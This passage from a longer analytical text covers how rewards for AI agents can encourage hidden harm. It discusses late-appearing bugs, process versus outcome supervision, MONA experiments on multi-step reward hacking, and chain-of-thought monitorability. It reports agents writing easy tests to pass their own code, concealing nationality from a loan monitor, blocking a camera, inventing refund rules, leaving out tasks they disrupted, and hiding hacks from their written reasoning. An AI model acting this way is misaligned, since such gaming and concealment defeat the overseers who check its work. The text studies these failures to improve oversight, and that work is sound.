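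His point about coercion depends on abilities that Composer hasn't shown, but his point about choosing signals doesn't. An airline could reward its agent when fewer customers write again about a refund, which is a real consequence and easy to count. The agent could reduce that number by getting refunds right, or by inventing a rule that customers can't ask about a refund for sixty days. Silver and Sutton's second level would catch the invented rule if customers were annoyed enough to complain, but not if they believed it was real.

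Silver and Sutton are right that measured consequences can improve on a rater's guess, because they add information that no transcript contains. But choosing what to measure has the same weakness as choosing what a success check compares.

### Which effects reach the reward

An effect can change a reward based on live use only if someone or something records it, it appears before the developer computes the reward, and the developer connects it to what the agent did. If the signal is a user's reaction, the user also has to feel the effect. Training favours behaviour whose good effects meet these conditions, and it does not discourage bad effects that fail any of them.

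| Effect of a coding agent's work | Recorded | Quick | Traceable to one action | Felt by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops working at once | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| The agent deletes the user's personal files | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bug appears after a month | If someone reports it | No | Only with some investigation | Perhaps |
| Untidy code slows down later work | Rarely | No | No, it builds up over many edits | Gradually |
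| The agent stops a colleague's program | Perhaps, on the colleague's side | Yes | If the logs are shared | Often not |

Live use has the clearest advantage in the second row. A product with many users will eventually produce even the rare deletions that sandbox training is likely to miss. But the developer learns about these deletions only because users have lost files, the harm that sandboxes are meant to prevent.

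Many other effects appear too late to count toward the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone finds a bug after 30 days, a model updated every five hours could have gone through 144 versions. The edit will already have been rewarded, and the bug can't lower that reward unless someone links it to the edit and adds a penalty later.

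Suppose Composer can write an edit quickly or carefully. Users keep 90% of the quick edits and 88% of the careful ones, perhaps because the careful ones take longer to arrive. A month later, 10% of the quick edits and 2% of the careful ones turn out to contain a bug that does enough harm to cancel the value of five kept edits.

| | Quick edit | Careful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after an hour | 0.90 | 0.88 |
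| Value after a month | 0.90 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40 | 0.88 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.78 |

Training on the first hour favours quick edits. If Cursor could link a fraction q of the bugs back to the edits that caused them, at their full cost, the advantage of the quick edit would become

0.02 − (0.10 − 0.02) × 5 × q = 0.02 − 0.4q

so careful edits would score higher once q exceeded 5%. Linking back even a small share of late bugs could therefore reverse the incentive, as long as the bugs it catches are reasonably typical. The penalty would also have to keep its full size. In its simulated training, Cursor doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, and that choice would preserve it.

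Linking a bug to the edit that caused it is difficult. A version-control system records who last changed each line, but a bug may come from two edits that were harmless separately. A penalty applied late would also be the kind of old data that Jackson and colleagues try to avoid. A developer could instead use bugs found late to build new tests or to train a model that predicts such bugs, though relying on predictions would bring back the errors of simulated hindsight.

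Tracing an effect to one action is hard even within a single session. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of one failed tool call among hundreds, which barely affects the final reward. A small unrequested change can easily have just as little effect on the reward if the user likes the rest of the work.

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback should help with faults that are visible in the result. But longer tasks also give users less opportunity to notice what the agent did along the way, and make it harder to tell which step caused a fault.

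Collecting feedback at a better time wouldn't make users feel harm that falls on someone else. ClashBench's agents often didn't mention the tasks they had shut down, so a satisfied user would have had no reason to complain. The airline customer might give her agent a thumbs-up on the day her brother loses his seat. He can complain to the airline, but his complaint will go to a different system under a different name. It will lower the agent's reward only if the airline has built a way to connect it to his sister's conversation.

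## Supervising steps and reasoning instead of results

When results arrive too late, or reach the wrong department, as the brother's complaint would, a developer can instead score how the agent works. *Process supervision* rewards the steps or reasoning behind a result, while *outcome supervision* rewards the result itself, as a success check does.

### The case for scoring steps

People often trust work before they have seen its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood each part and each stage of the plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Programmers similarly trust an algorithm because they can explain what each line contributes.

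Developers apply this idea to AI by dividing a long task into parts that a person can understand and rewarding the model for doing each part well. Suppose a system must find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It might clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, and summarise only those that were. A reviewer can judge each step without waiting to see how the person's health changes.

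Process supervision makes training possible where outcomes are unavailable. For example, developers can't wait twenty years to score a model's forecast of the effects of a vaccine policy. Training only on outcomes therefore favours skills with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos. Process supervision also gives an agent less reason to manipulate the outcome measure, because its reward doesn't depend on that measure.

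The main objection is that training on outcomes tends to work better. A developer can usually improve the score of a system made of well-understood parts by training all the parts together on the chosen measure, but the parts then lose their clear, separate roles. Early systems for vision and language had hand-designed stages, and end-to-end training replaced them because it worked better. Companies will be tempted to do the same with agents. However, modular parts can be cheaper when many products share them, and a system trained only on its final score may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The objection is also about performance on the chosen measure, so it is weaker when that measure omits something important.

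### Step scores in mathematics

The best-known early tests used mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on steps, using school-level problems. Training on final answers produced about as many correct answers and required less labelling, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best results cut the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

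Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The one trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the other. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the reward models' scores, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit them.

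Mathematics also has checkable answers, so researchers can test whether the step scores are any good. An airline has no answer key for whether its agent should have contacted the brother first. A reader can find a faulty step in a proof by reading the proof, but a tool call can look correct and still do harm because of a fact recorded elsewhere.

### Training each step on foresight

Scoring steps doesn't by itself stop an agent from using one step to get an undeserved reward at another. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. For example, a coding agent might write very easy tests and then write poor code that passes them.

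Ordinary reinforcement learning makes such plans worthwhile because it chooses each action for its effect on all later rewards:

choose a_i to maximise r(s_i, a_i) + expected sum over later steps j of γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j)

Here s_i is the state at step i, a_i is the action, r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount factor. Training credits the easy tests with the reward that the code receives later. This happens even if a judge scores every step, because the later scores still add to the value of the earlier action.

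*Myopic* (short-sighted) training drops the sum:

choose a_i to maximise r(s_i, a_i)

The easy tests now get no credit for the code's success, but neither does useful preparation. An airline agent that looks up the refund policy earns nothing at that moment, so it has no reason to learn to do so. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, fills this gap by adding a second term:

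choose a_i to maximise immediate reward(s_i, a_i) + approval(s_i, a_i)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the chance that the task succeeds. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a reward model trained on human judgements. Looking up the refund policy gets high approval because the overseer expects it to help. The agent still learns to take actions that help later, but it learns this from the overseer's foresight rather than from seeing which actions later earned a reward. The overseer can spend a long time on the estimate, and even run a prediction market or a research project, but it should not wait to see what the action led to.

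An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

- Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on to every later reward. All those rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward.
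- Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action, and the approval doesn't depend on later states. No path through a later state ends in a reward that counts. The agent has a control incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The agent can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one. The theorem also covers only the incentives that the reward creates, so a model might still carry out a multi-step hack by luck or because of habits from earlier training.

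### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The model was also rewarded for the share of its own tests that its code passed, and this reward had ten times the weight of the judge's score.

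The table shows the value each training method assigns to writing the tests. The scores are made up and leave out the experiment's penalty for long code.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reward for the code | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Value of writing these tests, ordinary training | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Value of writing these tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.09 |

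Ordinary training puts pressure on the agent to write easy tests, while MONA is indifferent between the two.

The results matched this analysis. With ordinary training, the measured reward rose, but the code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests because the agent had learned to write simple tests of its own. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards in ten runs each. Both agents sometimes tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

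In the second experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply, so its summaries were still conveying nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

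In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The reward for matching the loan records was therefore enough to produce the concealment without the penalty.

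The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. If the intended solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15, their total rewards are 0.95 and 1.85, so ordinary training favours the hack.

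In MONA, the approval for each action was based on the reward that a well-behaved agent could expect to earn afterwards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final results from the data released with the original study. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested settings between the two extremes, in which the agent counted rewards a limited number of steps ahead. The further ahead it looked, the more likely it was to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task at all. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking in some settings.

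These experiments support the theory in simple cases. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three environments so that hacking would be rewarded. They also instructed the programming model to write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at the problems to improve. In a further environment, two agents bid against each other in auctions and could have earned more by colluding. They tried it and their rewards spiked, but under ordinary training they returned to normal competition, which shows that ordinary training doesn't always learn a multi-step hack even when the hack would earn more reward.

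### What step approval costs

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that expert observers took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on the experts' approval would probably never have learned it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a discovery or a hack, and MONA gives up both kinds of strategy because the overseer can't tell them apart.

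The agent can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would collect by continuing from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this signal earns at least as much as the expert. At every step, the agent takes the action that looks best if the expert were to continue, while the expert may sometimes choose a worse one. But the agent gets no credit for a plan that works only if the later steps are also ones the expert wouldn't take.

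MONA also doesn't protect against hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the code could look up the expected output for each test without earlier preparation. This is a large exception for agents. In the CUDA example, a single command both attempts the installation and discards the errors. An airline agent can announce a nonexistent refund in one message. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but this is difficult when one command can delete a database.

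Judging every step also takes a lot of work. If each of Beam's 100 million training attempts had 50 steps, the overseer would have to judge 5 billion steps. Only automated overseers could do that, and they would misread things as AI judges already do.

Heath tested automated approval in the camera environment. One model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the absence of hacking may only mean that the agent had learned very little. The approval also depended on a model that already recognised the hack,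 whereas MONA is attractive because the overseer doesn't need to recognise it.

Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer reliably detect, and for special cases in which even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. For the systems of early 2025, they instead preferred closer monitoring and correcting the reward whenever someone noticed a hack.

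### When approval depends on outcomes

Showing an overseer what happens after the agent's step is an obvious way to improve the overseer's estimates, but it can bring back multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A second, unchanging copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the approval for the summary depended on whether that decision matched the records. The agent still received credit only for its own step, but it soon learned to write summaries that led the second model to use nationality.

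The theorem's proof assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states. If approval depends on the decision, the summary can affect the decision and, through it, the approval, so the agent gains by influencing the decision.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by how much they expect each to protect against hacking, with the safest first.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What the agent could still exploit |
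|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task itself | The overseer's mistakes about the single step |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The same, with more room for plans that the overseer can follow but not carry out |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Tricks that the predictor expects to score well and the overseer doesn't understand |
| Finishes the task itself in a simulator | Hints that lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly |
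| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The ranking is a reasoned guess. The loan experiment tested only a case close to the fourth row, with a model in place of the overseer.

### Reconciling foresight with hindsight

Judges see an attempt's consequences before scoring it in hindsight simulation but not in MONA, so the two methods guard against different hacks. A judge with hindsight can catch the shopping chatbot's false claim about 8K resolution, which a customer relying on foresight would reward. But hindsight feedback would also reward the loan summary's hidden use of nationality, whereas MONA would not. Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight feedback as a remedy for a single-step problem. For very capable future systems, they expect it to be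 safer to use foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways.

One possible compromise is to let a simulated outcome lower a score but never raise it. The overseer scores each step before and after seeing the outcome, and the lower score counts, so no step can earn more than the overseer gave it in advance. The television figures below come from the earlier example, in which the set has a 30% chance of being suitable. For the loans, suppose the overseer gives either summary 0.8 beforehand, and afterwards 1 if the decision matches the records and 0 if it doesn't.

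| Step | Score before the outcome | Average of the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | 0.9 | −0.43 |
| "The listing doesn't say" | 0 | 0 |
| Summary that gives away nationality | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Summary that doesn't | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The rule deters the false claim but still favours the biased summary, because avoiding a bad outcome helps the score as much as achieving a good one. The two cases differ in whether the measured outcome is the one wanted. The customer wants an 8K television, but the developer doesn't want decisions that match records determined by nationality.

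Simulated outcomes can therefore give judges the benefit of hindsight without bringing back multi-step hacking if three conditions hold:

- Training credits each step only with its own score.
- The consequences follow from the step through known facts or fixed rules. If a person or a model has to continue the task in the simulation, the agent can gain by influencing them.
- The developer would be content with a good result on the outcome measure however the agent achieved it.

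Such an outcome measure is very hard to find for a whole task, and a developer who had one could use ordinary reinforcement learning. Single facts are easier to measure. Suppose the airline's agent is about to cancel the reservation. A program could run the cancellation on a copy of the database and report to the overseer that it releases two seats, one of which belongs to a passenger who has said nothing in the conversation. No one has to continue the task, and the agent can't use persuasion to change the number reported. The overseer then decides whether cancelling is right, with better information than the transcript provides.

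This stays within the theorem, because the state that an action directly produces is part of that action's step. Farquhar and colleagues are stricter and would rather keep observed consequences out of the approval altogether. But the theorem would not cover a simulated phone call three weeks later. If one model plays the angry brother and another plays an employee who consults the agent's notes, the agent can improve its score by writing notes that mislead the employee.

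The shopping experiments in *RLHS* come close to meeting the conditions, since a table that the chatbot can't change determines how well a product suits the customer. The chatbot does influence the simulated customer, but the customer makes only one choice, and its result is easy to measure. Longer tasks with more people would leave more room for exploitation.

### Consequences that nobody foresees

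An overseer that reads only the transcript still can't approve or disapprove of effects it doesn't think of. If it doesn't think of the brother, it judges the cancellation by how much that helps the sister. It may even give lower approval to asking him first, because asking delays her refund.

MONA limits what the agent can gain from such an oversight. Suppose an agent adds a false note to the booking at step three, and the note helps an unauthorised cancellation get past the judge at step nine. Ordinary training credits the note with the later success and so teaches the agent to write more false notes. Under MONA, step nine contributes nothing to the value of step three, and training reinforces the note only if it looks useful when the agent writes it. This removes the incentive to exploit the judge's ignorance over several steps, but doesn't penalise doing so. MONA also doesn't protect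 the brother any better if cancelling at once looks like the best single step.

### What written reasoning can reveal

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can contain evidence that the tool replies lack. In ClashBench, agents often recognised that they were about to disrupt someone else's task and then left this out of their final message. A monitor (a program or model that checks for signs of trouble) could detect the conflict from reasoning that mentions it, even if the tool replies don't show who owns the other task.

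An agent's written reasoning can sometimes fill in evidence missing from what the scorer sees, but only if the agent knew about it. The reasoning would not reveal the hidden changes to security clearances in the ServiceNow copy, or a payment request that the network delivered twice, because the agent didn't know about them either.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring of an agent's reasoning as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. All five have to hold, so monitoring fails if the relevant thought never appears in the written reasoning, and it can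 also fail if a weak monitor misses a problem that the agent wrote about openly.

### When the reward depends on the reasoning

A reward can also cover an agent's written reasoning, for example by subtracting points when the agent writes that it will take a shortcut. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The estimate, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), comes from a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

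| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly acknowledged ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking-related words, so counting suspicious words was a particularly poor way to measure how often the model cheated.

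In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The comparison is less informative about the rise in hacking, because the quoted passage doesn't give the hacking rate for the second run.

Training can easily produce this result. Suppose two attempts use the same shortcut and pass the same check, but only one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. If a judge reads the reasoning and penalises shortcuts, that attempt gets the lower score, and the update makes such mentions less likely. The update makes the shortcut itself less likely only if the judge also catches the attempts that don't mention it. Once the score depends on the reasoning, the agent can make its reasoning look better without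 improving its work, just as it could with the rest of the log by discarding error messages in the CUDA example.

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward removes this direct pressure but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a faulty reward can make the reasoning less revealing. It also notes that because the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that developers score, training on the output can affect the reasoning too. In the loan experiment, the agent similarly concealed its use of nationality even when the monitor rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

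A developer can still use the reasoning to find faults in the reward. If an agent writes that a test only counts files, the developer can fix the test, which changes the task without rewarding the agent for writing differently. But a developer who repeatedly discards models with worrying reasoning and keeps the rest is also selecting for reasoning that looks clean, though far more slowly than a penalty would.

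### Reasoning that models don't need to write

Written reasoning is most useful as evidence when a model can't do a task without it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained. The company found this reassuring because models with so little control can't easily keep things out of their reasoning.

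By November, the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' abilities to solve problems without writing out any reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which should make monitoring harder. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to their internal design improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

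Not scoring a model's reasoning is only a partial remedy. A developer can avoid penalizing the written reasoning, but making the model better at its basic task also improves its ability to reason without writing the steps down, and developers have every reason to keep doing that.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar trends in models it tested before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

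The institute used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that were estimated to take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

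These tests measure what models can do, and in the second one the models had explicit instructions. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring worthwhile. But most decisions that affect third parties take far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A person needs only a few seconds to notice that a reservation has a second passenger and that asking him would use another turn, and an agent could weigh this without writing any of it down.

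An omission from the reasoning is therefore as ambiguous as an omission from the CUDA log. If the airline agent's reasoning never mentions the brother, the agent may have overlooked him, or it may have considered him and decided to cancel anyway. A monitor would need other evidence to distinguish the two, such as whether the agent behaves differently when the second passenger is a small child who can't travel alone.
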